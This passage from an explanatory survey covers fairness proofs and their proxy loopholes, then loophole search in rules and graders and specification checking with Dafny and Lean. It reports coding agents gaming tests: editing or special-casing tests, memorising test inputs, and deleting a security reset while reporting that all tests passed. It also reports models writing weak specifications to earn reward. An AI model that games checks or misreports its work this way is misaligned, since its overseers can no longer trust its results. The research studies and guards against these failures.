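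I would trust the test more than the proof for estimating how many current applicants a model treats unfairly. If applicants can change their answers to suit the model, I would trust the proof more.

 

### Proving fairness without revealing the model

All of these verifiers need the model's weights, which most providers want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to give each customer a fairness certificate along with the decision.

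The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the provider can't later claim that it came from different weights. When a customer applies, the provider proves that it used the committed model to make the decision and that it computed the certificate correctly.

The certificate is a distance that is supposed to guarantee that anyone whose unprotected attributes are within that distance of the customer's would get the same decision, whatever their protected attributes. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each, so the provider can compute the distance with an algorithm that starts in the customer's region and works outwards until it reaches the nearest point where the decision changes. The algorithm repeats this for each value of the protected attribute and reports the smallest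 distance. To reduce the computation needed for the proof, the algorithm uses a simpler calculation that can understate a distance but never overstate it.

As printed, the main algorithm measures how far the customer is from a change of decision for each value of the protected attribute, but doesn't check that the decision is the same for all the values. A model that approved all men and refused all women could get a large certificate, because no change in the other attributes would alter anyone's decision. Proving that the decisions match would close this loophole and would require one more run of the network for each value.

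The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each. On the German credit data, producing a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average, and the proof was 43.5 kilobytes. Customers can check a proof in seconds. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and Yadav and colleagues say the method may not be practical for very large models.

The commitment stops a provider from showing an auditor one model and using another on customers, as long as everyone checks against the same published string. It also exposes a provider that changes its model after the audit. Yadav and colleagues didn't implement the commitment in their system, since earlier work covers how to do it. Selecting a favourable sample no longer helps the provider, because the certificate doesn't depend on a sample.

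A provider can still choose a favourable definition of fairness. The proof covers only what the model does with its inputs, so the provider can also feed the model false information, such as a miscalculated credit score. Each certificate concerns one customer, so it doesn't cover approval rates across groups.

### A proof that certifies a loophole

Suppose a lender's model uses only postcodes, not group membership. It approves everyone in one postcode and refuses everyone else. In group A, 90% of people live in that postcode, compared with 20% in group B.

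The fairness query searches for two applicants who differ only in their group. Two such applicants have the same postcode, so they always get the same decision. The query has no solution, so the proof holds for every possible applicant. But the model approves 90% of group A and 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 20/90, or 0.22.

The proof is correct, so a better solver wouldn't help. The model exploits a loophole if the people who wrote the rule also wanted to stop lenders from using a stand-in for group membership, but not if they wanted only to stop lenders from using group membership directly.

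### Widening the definition of "similar"

One remedy is to let the two applicants in the query differ in postcode as well as group. The solver would then quickly find one applicant inside the favoured postcode and one outside it. Biswas and Rajan tried such queries, including whether a network is fair by race when the two people may also differ in marital status. Fairify returned a verdict on 21 or 22 of the 25 networks within an hour, depending on the query, and again proved none of them fair as a whole.

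Somebody has to decide which attributes to treat this way. Ignoring postcodes completely would also stop an insurer from charging more in areas that flood.

In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) instead learn the measure of similarity from data. In one version, they train a simple model to predict the protected attribute from the other attributes, then ignore the differences between applicants that help the model predict it. Postcode predicts group well in the example, so two applicants from different postcodes could count as similar. The method needs representative data, and a simple linear predictor can miss attributes that predict the protected attribute only in combination.

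Their method uses mixed-integer programming to compute an upper limit on how much the score can differ between two similar applicants, whereas Fairify and CertiFair check whether the decision can change. The solver can stop at any time and still return a valid limit. With a cutoff of 180 seconds, it gave informative limits for networks with two hidden layers of up to 2,048 neurons each, far larger than the networks in the Fairify, CertiFair and FairProof experiments.

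Limiting differences in scores avoids a problem with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a rule says that applicants whose incomes differ by less than $1,000 must get the same decision. Someone earning $30,000 must get the same decision as someone earning $30,900, who must get the same one as someone earning $31,800, and so on. The only way to satisfy the rule for everyone is to ignore income. A limit on score differences lets the score rise gradually with income, although a lender that turns the score into a decision still has to choose a cutoff.

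This may explain part of Khedr and Shoukry's results. When their rule allowed small differences in numerical attributes, they proved 100% of regions fair for an Adult network trained with the penalty. If the rule covered the full range of every numerical attribute, that network must ignore age and working hours within each region. It was still 82.3% accurate. On the law school data, the same rule cut the share of positive decisions from 21.5% to 9.1%, and they could prove only 52% of regions fair.

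Benussi and colleagues also found that removing protected attributes from the inputs could still leave large differences in scores. For applicants at a distance of 0.25 or more on the study's scale, the upper limit on the difference exceeded 0.5 for every model. A difference that large is enough to change a decision, though the real differences may be smaller. Training with the mixed-integer method lowered the limits by orders of magnitude, but it took between 9 minutes and almost 12 hours per network, compared with 30 seconds or less for ordinary training.

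### Causal and group-level proofs

Under a causal definition, a model is fair if it would have made the same decision about an applicant had they belonged to the other group. Changing the group also changes whatever the group influences, which may include where the applicant lives. An applicant from group B who lives outside the favoured postcode might have lived inside it as a member of group A, and the model would then have approved them. A verifier can search for such cases, but only with a causal model of how group membership affects postcodes. If the causal model includes no such effect, the lender passes again. Data on who lives where can't establish the effect alone, because different causes could produce the same figures.

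A group-level proof deals with the impact ratio directly, but it needs a population model, which gives the probability of each kind of applicant. With the true figures for the two groups, the ratio is 0.22 and the lender fails. If the population model wrongly put 75% of group B in the favoured postcode, the ratio would be 0.83, and a verifier could produce a valid proof from that model that the lender passes. A provider that supplies its own population model can therefore cheat much as it could by selecting a sample. Even an accurate model becomes outdated when people move or different people apply.

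Khedr and Shoukry describe two tools for such proofs. FairSquare computes the rates by numerical integration, but doesn't scale well to neural networks. VeriFair works with large networks by sampling from the population model, and its guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. This is close to ordinary testing with simulated applicants. An auditor who can draw a random sample of real applicants can estimate the same ratio without a population model. Proof therefore adds less for a rule about averages than for individual fairness, which a single rare pair of applicants can violate.

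## Experiments: adversarial search for loopholes in graders, rewards and rules

Experimenters use adversarial search to find loopholes in tax codes, drug-patent rules and game designs because these are mostly prose, unlike fairness rules, which are mostly arithmetic. They often use the same method on graders, the programs or models that score an AI system's work in training or evaluation.

To measure how well a search works, researchers need loopholes they already know about. They can remove the amendment that closed a loophole in an old rule, plant a fault in a grader, or withhold some of the tests that a program should pass. They then let a model or a testing tool search, and count how many of the loopholes it finds or how often it exploits them.

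### Rediscovering loopholes in old regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings. Thirty-two reproduce real rules, including an American insider-trading rule and the National Basketball Association's salary cap, without the amendments that later closed their loopholes. A language model wrote another 20 with planted loopholes, and people checked them. The remaining 20 retell the planted cases in invented worlds, so a model can't rely on what it knows about real institutions.

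In each setting, a language model (Qwen3-30B-A3B) reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan to score as high as possible. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences from a written description of how the setting behaves, and computes a score. The planning model sees neither the list nor the description.

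A plan that breaks the current rules gets a reward of 0. Any other plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six plans in its batch. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write plans like those with the highest rewards. A run has ten rounds of six plans, so it is limited to 60 plans.

Gemini then compares the plans with the missing amendments. Recall is the share of amendments whose loophole at least one plan exploited, and precision is the share of plans that match an amendment. Liu and colleagues also tried three methods that had the same budget but left the model's weights unchanged. One-pass sampling generated all the plans without feedback, repeated prompting showed the model each new patch, and evolutionary search combined and altered the best plans.

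| Search method | Precision, historical | Recall, historical | Recall, planted | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass sampling | 84.34% | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 79.32% | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 78.73% | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.85% | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules, but in the invented worlds it did worse than sampling 60 plans. According to Liu and colleagues, each invented world is built around one loophole, so further rounds add little once the model has found it. Memory may also play a part, since the model's training data probably described many of the historical loopholes, and reinforcement learning may have made the model better at recalling them.

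The same doubt applies to the most striking case, the drug-patent setting. The search generated patches in the same order as the real reforms, starting with a change Congress made in 2003, then a restriction from a 2013 Supreme Court decision, then limits Congress has considered but not passed. But the model may well have read about all of these debates.

A single plan can also produce high recall. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its setting because it listed several tricks at once.

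### Why patching didn't end the search

After each round, the system writes a rule forbidding each successful exploit and adds it to the model's instructions. Liu and colleagues extended this loop from 10 to 100 rounds in five historical settings. The runs produced 219 distinct loopholes and 198 patches, and new loopholes kept appearing until the end.

The patches often banned the visible form of an exploit but left the incentive behind it in place. Suppose a rule rewards hospitals for short stays, and some respond by sending patients home too early. If a patch bans discharge within 24 hours, those hospitals can discharge patients after 25, whereas removing the reward when a patient has to be readmitted addresses the incentive. In the experiment, later plans often kept the old exploit and described it in language that complied with the patches.

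The patches did have an effect. In four of the five settings, scores peaked early and then declined. In the final round, 0% of plans passed in four settings and 17% passed in the fifth. Rules that reject nearly every plan may reject honest ones too, so a regulator who patched this way would also have to check what the rules still allow.

Multiplying every penalty in the scoring criteria by 20 didn't solve the problem either. It delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on recall.

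### How far to trust the simulator and the judge

Gemini 3 Flash simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and judged the matches, so a blind spot in that model could affect the whole experiment. Liu and colleagues compared its output on two of these tasks with human judgement.

To check how Gemini matched plans to amendments, two people labelled 100 pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. Gemini's answer agreed with the final label on 93 pairs. Three of its 50 matches were wrong because the plan merely did what the amendment required, and four of its 50 non-matches were wrong. The two people agreed on only 83 pairs, so whether a plan exploits a particular loophole is often debatable.

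The simulator did somewhat worse at translating plans into actions, a step on which every reward in training depended. Annotators judged whether its translations of 64 plans were reasonable, and 89.8% of their verdicts were favourable. The simulator had recorded no action for 18 of the plans, and no annotator disputed this. For the other 46, both annotators accepted the translation only 74% of the time.

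A model could also learn to exploit the simulator instead of the rules. To test for this, Liu and colleagues showed the planning model 441 pairs of plans and asked which plan in each pair would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, which they take as evidence that it wasn't exploiting the simulator. This is fairly weak evidence, because training can reinforce behavior that raises the score even if the model can't predict which plans will score higher.

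None of these checks shows that a plan would withstand review by a real regulator or court. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of economic damage.

### Fuzzing a grader before training

When a grader rewards a wrong answer, training can teach the model to give more answers like it. The grader is the specification here, so each wrong answer it accepts is a loophole. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) proposes using fuzzing to look for such answers before training starts. Fuzzing means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs.

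Ray wrote pairs of graders for arithmetic answers, tool calls (the structured text a model uses to operate other software) and short programs. One grader in each pair had common faults, such as accepting the first number anywhere in an answer or running only the tests that the model can see, and the other was stricter. A fuzzer then produced altered answers, and any that the faulty grader accepted but the strict one rejected was a candidate exploit.

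The faulty graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict graders accepted none. In arithmetic, first requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28. Then adding a check for contradictory answers removed none of those 28, and finally a tighter numerical comparison removed all of them.

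Ray then ran a simple search program that chose among answer templates and kept those that scored well. The program finished with an average reward of 0.97 against the faulty arithmetic grader, though the strict grader accepted only 15% of its answers. Against the strict grader, reward and correctness were both 0.76.

The experiment is small. It is also partly circular, because Ray planted the faults, designed the altered answers to trigger them and wrote the strict graders. A strict grader that catches every planted fault may still have faults that its author didn't think of. The test on existing software is more informative. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer, so another developer might reasonably accept them.

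Low error rates can also be misleading. The open-source validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many inputs a grader could parse alongside how many it got wrong.

### Coding agents and the tests they can see

Software tests are the most common graders for AI systems that write code, and three benchmarks measure how often these systems pass the tests without completing the task.

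*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives coding agents tasks that they cannot pass honestly. The researchers took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. In one version of each task they changed the expected result of a single test, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the written description and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had cheated. Published benchmarks sometimes contain such contradictions by accident, and a prover can sometimes establish that one exists, but the researchers planted these themselves and so knew where they were.

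GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one altered test. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a test and handled it as a special case.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects. With loose instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contest problems with contradictory tests. Instructions to stop and explain any faulty test reduced the rate to 1%. On the software tasks, letting GPT-5 hand the problem to a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, though this option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but also made agents worse at ordinary tasks.

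*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard contest problems, most of which could be solved honestly, and let them read and edit the test files. Outright hacking was rare on the 145 clearly stated problems, with one case for OpenAI's Codex, three for Anthropic's Claude Code and one for Google's Gemini CLI. On the nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, the counts were four, three and two, respectively. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the pattern suggests that faulty tests encourage cheating.

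Claude Code also wrote "heuristic" solutions to 21% of the clearly stated problems. These programs handle many inputs correctly but don't solve the general problem. Gabor and colleagues count them separately because they may be honest best efforts.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used much larger tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, such as sorting and filtering in a database. Hidden tests combined the features, as the written specification said users would. A reference program passed both sets for every task, so honest success was possible. The measure is

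gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests. On tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points. On tasks over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in task size, though the fit is loose (R² = 0.21). In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

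Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which goes too far if the term implies an attempt to game the tests. An agent can make an honest mistake and write features that work separately but fail together. Such a program still exposes a loophole in the visible tests, whatever the agent intended.

### Play-testing against a design document

*A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (Lee, Jeong et al., 2026) tested how faithfully nine coding agents built video games from 100 long design documents. Most agents would have scored almost perfectly if the games had only needed to compile and run. Games by the best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 98.7% of the compile-and-run checks but scored only 77 out of 100 for following the design.

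For each document, the researchers drew up a fixed list of requirements, averaging 69 rules about what should happen and 32 constraints. A testing agent then wrote bots to play the games. In normal play, a bot started at the beginning and used only the player's controls. In adversarial play, the tester first put the game into the situation described in a rule, and the bot played on from there. For example, one rule required the hull's strength to drop to zero when the oxygen ran out. In one build, the screen showed a message that the player had drowned, but the hull stayed at 100.

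Normal play gave conclusive evidence about 21.7% of the rules, and adversarial play raised this to 74.4%. Of the 52.7 points gained, 41.1 came from rules that the game followed and 11.6 from rules that it broke. The game broke about 22% of the rules that only adversarial play could test conclusively, compared with about 3% of the rules that normal play could.

### More searching or different searching

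A search can find shallow loopholes in very few queries. Against Ray's faulty graders, a search found an exploit within two queries in at least 94% of trials for arithmetic and tool calls, and within four queries in every trial.

Repeating the same search soon stops helping. In the historical SocioHack settings, the first ten strategies that reinforcement learning discovered covered 60.94% of the amendments, and all the later ones added only 0.31 points. In a controlled comparison by Lee and colleagues on 86 rules, one round of normal play settled 40.5% of the rules. A second round of normal play raised this to 41.0%, while a round of adversarial play with the same budget raised it to 48.5%, so starting from a different situation helped more than playing again. The gain of 8 points is much smaller than the 52.7 points in the main results, where adversarial play also had extra attempts.

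The system being tested also searches for loopholes. In ImpossibleBench, allowing agents several submissions raised the share of ordinary software tasks they solved from 80% to 83%, averaged across models, and their cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. In SpecBench, letting agents refine their programs for longer didn't close the gap and sometimes widened it.

Even the best search in SocioHack missed 39% of the loopholes that regulators had already closed, and an exploiter needs only one.

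### Recognising what the search finds

Zhong and colleagues tested language models as oracles on runs in which the agent was known to have cheated. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks.

Gabor and colleagues got better results, also on contest problems. With GPT-5 as the judge on clearly stated problems, they found one false alarm and no missed cases. However, they had only 12 confirmed cases in total, and nobody read every program that passed the automatic checks.

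Hidden tests were a less accurate oracle. In EvilGenie, fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic solutions passed both sets of tests because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

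Asking the exploiting model to check itself works even worse. When Liu and colleagues showed their trained model the loopholes it had exploited, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. Refusals didn't help much either, because models often refused when asked directly to find a loophole but almost never when asked to maximise a score, even though their plans exploited the same loopholes.

All of these oracles relied on an answer key or a human reviewer, but no answer key exists for unknown loopholes. In SocioHack's historical settings, 12.8% of the distinct plans produced by reinforcement learning matched no amendment. Liu and colleagues report this share as a measure of novelty, but a plan can also fail to match because it exploits nothing. Telling such a plan from a new loophole takes someone who knows the field, and Liu and colleagues recommend that experts verify any loophole before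 anyone acts on it.

### How capable the tester has to be

SocioHack comes closest to a direct comparison of testers. Liu and colleagues trained four smaller models on the historical settings, which recovered between 46% and 52% of the amendments. The original 30-billion-parameter model recovered 54% by one-pass sampling, without training. A stronger model with a simple method can therefore find more than a weaker one with a better method.

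The model a developer tests may also differ from the one that later exploits the rule. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied what happens when reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a customer-service agent can avoid bad ratings by not inviting angry customers to rate it. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

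They compared four pairs of publicly available models, each consisting of a model before and after this training. In every pair, the later model gamed its specification 32% to 170% more often than the earlier one. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because the training included many coding problems.

Part of the rise may reflect ability, since some of the earlier models struggled with the harder settings and couldn't have exploited them. Either way, tests of the earlier model would have underestimated how much the later one gamed. Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

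More capable models exploit loopholes more in some tests and less in others. In SpecBench, where every task has an honest solution, models with higher scores on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps. On ImpossibleBench's software tasks, which models can pass only by cheating, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats ImpossibleBench as a measure of whether models can fabricate a pass, and its own tasks as a measure of whether they take shortcuts when an honest route exists. A strong model may therefore look trustworthy on tasks it can solve but cheat on ones it can't. Gabor and colleagues saw hacking decline across Anthropic's successive reasoning models, but they couldn't rule out that it had only moved to harder problems.

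Better access can partly make up for a weaker tester. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, to play and judge games built by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Luna had the list of requirements and could set up any situation in a game to test it. A regulator with a draft tax rule can't set up situations in an economy this way, so it has to rely more on testers who are at least as inventive as the people or models that will look for ways around the rule.

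## Experiments: checking the specification itself

A rule written as a formula is easier to test than a tax rule, because software can generate thousands of candidate programs, use a verifier to find the ones that satisfy the formula, and run those to see how they behave.

Experiments on a specification can reveal two faults in it. It may accept too much, so bad programs pass along with good ones, or it may contradict the intent, so no good program can pass. The first fault is easy to overlook because nothing fails. The second causes failures, but people and AI agents may respond by changing the program instead of the specification.

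### Searching for a rival program

DafnyCert, the tool by Silva and colleagues, looks for the first fault in programs written in Dafny. It classifies a specification as strong if every valid input has exactly one allowed output, and as weak if at least one input has two or more.

DafnyCert first tries to prove that the specification is strong. If y and y′ are outputs for the same input x, the claim is:

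if the specification allows y for x and also allows y′ for x, then y = y′

To test this claim, DafnyCert writes a short method that calls the original method twice on the same input and asserts that the results match. Dafny checks a call using only the called method's specification, not its code, so a proof of the assertion shows that the specification alone guarantees matching results.

The method from the opening section, which counts a ladder's missing rungs, can't pass this check because its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. Both 0 and 462 meet that requirement, so the verifier can't prove that two answers always match.

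A failed proof doesn't establish that a specification is weak, because verifiers also fail to prove true claims. Another method in the study adds each neighbouring pair of numbers in a list. Its specification fixes the length of the answer and the value of every element, but Dafny didn't automatically prove that two lists with the same elements are equal, and it needed a few lines of hints to complete the proof.

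When the proof fails, DafnyCert looks for evidence of weakness in four steps:

1. It generates up to 200 valid inputs and records the original program's output for each.
2. It makes small changes to the program, such as adding 1 to a result or swapping two elements of a list. Each changed program is a mutant.
3. It asks the verifier to check each mutant against the unchanged specification and discards those that fail.
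4. It runs the surviving mutants on the recorded inputs and looks for an output that differs from the original's.

For the ladder, one mutant deletes the whole calculation and returns 0. The verifier accepts it because 0 is not negative. DafnyCert then runs both programs on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The original computes a gap of 463 between the floor and the rung, and returns (463 − 1)/1 = 462. The mutant returns 0, although nobody could climb that ladder without extra rungs. The two programs and the input on which they differ form a certificate of weakness, which anyone with Dafny can recheck.

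Valid inputs can be hard to generate. The ladder method requires rung heights that are positive and strictly increasing, and a random list rarely meets both conditions. DafnyCert therefore uses the input conditions to build lists that satisfy them. With this guidance, it found at least one valid input for 96.4% of the methods in the study, compared with 87.8% without it.

The last step is essential because many mutants behave exactly like the original. For 324 methods, DafnyCert verified some mutants but found no certificate, so it fell back on a simpler rule that treats any surviving mutant as a sign of a weak specification. This rule wrongly classified 61 of the 72 strong specifications in this group as weak.

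### How many specifications were weak

Silva and colleagues ran DafnyCert on 3,910 verified methods from two public benchmarks. It certified 3,570 of them (91.3%) automatically, and the researchers and an AI agent produced certificates for the rest. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak. These counts don't show how common weak specifications are in practice, because the larger benchmark came from asking a language model to write one strong and one weak specification for each problem.

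The errors in the benchmarks' own labels are more informative. In the larger benchmark, 359 files contained a single method whose specification was labeled "strong". DafnyCert's certificates proved that 252 of these specifications (70.2%) were weak. People labeled the smaller benchmark and erred less often. Of the 185 specifications they called strong, 19 (10.3%) were weak.

In a sample of 491 methods from the larger benchmark, 69% of the weak specifications accepted a mutant that only returned default values. A reviewer could look for this weakness without special software by asking whether a program that always returned 0 or an empty list would pass.

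Other benchmark makers have found the same fault by hand. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 formal specifications, many of which a language model translated from one language to another. A model compared each translation with its source, partly to catch requirements that the translator had replaced with something trivially true. When the researchers inspected a random sample themselves, they still found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions. Some had lost requirements in translation, while in others the people who wrote the original had left them out.

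### When several answers are acceptable

Some specifications deliberately allow several outputs. For example, a specification for factoring 14 accepts both "2 and 7" and "7 and 2". DafnyCert would class such a specification as weak, even though every output it allows is correct.

Some of the 252 specifications that the benchmark labeled "strong" and DafnyCert proved weak may still have been labeled correctly, because the two define "strong" differently. The benchmark's label was supposed to mean that a specification captured the task, whereas DafnyCert's means that it allows only one output. A specification that allows more than one output can't capture a task with only one right answer, but it may capture a task with several.

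A strong specification can also be wrong. One that always required exactly one rung too many would allow a single output for every ladder, so DafnyCert would certify it as strong. This happened with one specification in the human-labelled benchmark, which people had marked as weak and DafnyCert certified as strong. Silva and colleagues found that it did determine a single behaviour, but not the one in the task description.

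DafnyCert also assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input, which rules out randomised algorithms. All of its test programs were short, self-contained exercises, and Silva and colleagues expect industrial code to be harder.

### Changing the specification instead

Engineers can also mutate the specification and leave the program unchanged. Suppose a sorting program verifies against a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. If an engineer adds the condition that the output must be as long as the input, and the same program still verifies, then the original specification evidently left out a property that the program satisfies. A person can then decide whether the omission matters.

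According to Silva and colleagues, a 2024 tool called IronSpec combines specification mutations with sanity checks and proofs. It found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug let an incorrect implementation pass verification. Other researchers had already reported similar faults in verified distributed systems. The IronSpec result is better evidence that weak specifications occur in serious projects than the benchmark counts are, though ten bugs in six systems don't give a general rate.

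### Training a model to write weak specifications

Training can also produce weak specifications. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write Dafny specifications for existing code. At first they rewarded a model when its output compiled and the verifier accepted it. More and more of the model's specifications passed, but their quality kept falling. The model had learned to drop any clause the verifier might reject, leaving specifications that were easy to prove and described little of what the code did.

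Here the verifier's acceptance was serving as the specification for the model's work, and weak output was a loophole in it. Yan and colleagues added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. The verifier checks two implications:

- Every input that the reference allows, the new specification must also allow.
- For those inputs, every output that the new specification allows, the reference must also allow.

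For the ladder, "the answer is the smallest number of rungs that works" implies "the answer is not negative", so the first is at least as strong as the second. The extra reward stopped the fall in quality but slightly lowered the share of specifications that verified. However, another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the references, and nobody checked them one by one. If a reference omits a requirement, a model can omit it too and still get the reward.

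A model that writes programs for a fixed specification can cheat more directly. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways: weakening what the program must guarantee, excluding the difficult inputs, or inserting an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. The paper's training system therefore extracts the specification from each submitted program and requires an exact match with the one it supplied. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, while a partial proof that leaves the specification unchanged scores between 0 and 1. This check protects the specification from the model but does not fix a specification that was too weak to begin with.

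### Detecting contradictions before an agent starts work

If a test suite contradicts the task it is meant to check, every program that passes the tests fails the task. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, coding agents often wrote such programs anyway. In an example from *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), the task required an agent to keep a security measure that resets a user's session identifier. Given an altered test, the agent deleted the reset and reported that all tests passed.

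Their tool, also called SpecGuard, tries to find the contradiction before any agent starts. It uses Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. Three AI agents, all running on the same language model, prepare the material:

- The first reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification of the intended behaviour.
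- The second translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them.
- The third writes a connector, which feeds each test's input to the specification and compares the result with what the test demands.

If the first agent saw the tests, it might copy an error from them into the specification, and the contradiction would disappear.

One task concerned Django, a Python framework for building websites. The description required years to appear with four digits, so that year 1 becomes "0001", but an altered test checked for "001". The first agent wrote a rule that adds zeros until the text has four characters. The connector applied the rule to year 1, got "0001", and compared it with "001". Lean then proved that the specification fails the test, which means that any program that follows the specification must fail it too.

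Lean proves this by running the specification on the test's input, so the proof itself is easy. The hard part is producing a specification, a translation and a connector that fit together, and SpecGuard returns "inconclusive" if it can't produce them.

An executable specification gives one output for each input, so SpecGuard could report a false conflict when a description allows several answers and a test requires a different one than the specification gives. SpecGuard also can't find tests that accept too much, because a test suite that checks very little is compatible with any description. A developer would need something like DafnyCert's search for rival programs to find that weakness.

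### Comparison with a judge and with ordinary execution

Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 real software tasks in which they had altered the tests to contradict the description. They compared it with two simpler methods. In one, a language model with access to the code and tests judged each task five times, and the majority decided. In the other, agents wrote the model of intended behaviour in ordinary Python and ran it against the tests, without a proof. All the results below are for GPT-5.6 Sol:

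| Method | Conflict detected | Of all tasks, with a proof | Conflict missed | Inconclusive | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | $0.26 |
| Model as judge | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | $0.84 |
| SpecGuard, given both test versions | 73.9% | 67.0% | 4.9% | 21.2% | $0.46 |
| Python model, given both test versions | 74.8% | none | 3.2% | 22.1% | $0.45 |

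On the same tasks with their original tests, SpecGuard wrongly reported a conflict in 6.0% of cases and the judge in 2.3%.

The judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. But SpecGuard declared only 8.1% of the contradictory tasks sound, compared with 39.8% for the judge. That advantage depends on what a developer does with inconclusive results. If the developer lets those tasks through, SpecGuard misses 43% of the conflicts, slightly more than the judge. Holding them back stops about 92% of the contradictory tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. SpecGuard is therefore most useful when somebody has time to look at the inconclusive cases.

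The last two rows show that the proof adds little to detection. In both, the agents saw the original and altered tests side by side, without knowing which was which, so they could identify the disputed behaviour. With that help, the Python model found almost exactly as many conflicts as SpecGuard. Running a separately written model of the task finds the contradiction. The Lean proof lets other people recheck it without trusting the AI agents' verdict, but a developer who only wants a warning may not need the proof. In a further test on 95 programming-contest problems, SpecGuard detected 80 conflicts by execution and proved none.

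Detection rates also depended on the model. Claude Fable 5 detected the most conflicts from the altered tests alone, 72.8%, with false alarms on 4.0% of sound tasks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, detected 58.5%, with false alarms on 12.0%. The share of conflicts with a proof varied much less, from 47.0% to 51.1% across four models.

### Whether the formal versions were faithful

Lean can check that a formal specification fails a formal test, but not that either one means the same as the original text. An auditor with Lean experience therefore examined 60 certificates, 15 from each of four models. All 60 came from tasks with a real conflict, so every verdict was right. The auditor judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from Kimi K3.

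One certificate concerned Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The task was to make saving a figure work, but the altered test required an error. The formal specification could not represent an error, so the connector always returned "fail" without checking the test's contents. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but it would have accepted the same proof for any test. SpecGuard's own requirement for a certificate therefore had a loophole, which a person had to find.

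One person scored the audit. It covered only certificates whose verdicts were right, so it didn't measure how faithful the formal versions were when SpecGuard raised a false alarm.

Biyani and Dvijotham also examined 99 runs in which SpecGuard had wrongly cleared a contradictory task. The error was in the connector in 69% of them, in the specification in 20% and in the translation of the tests in 8%. None came from Lean's proof checking. Two accurate formal descriptions can still be incompatible, for example if one represents a date as text and the other as a set of numbers.

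Tasks were harder to formalise when the disputed behaviour depended on stored test data. SpecGuard certified conflicts in 25% of these runs, compared with 63% of runs where the behaviour depended only on explicit inputs. It gave the wrong verdict in 27% of the runs with stored data.

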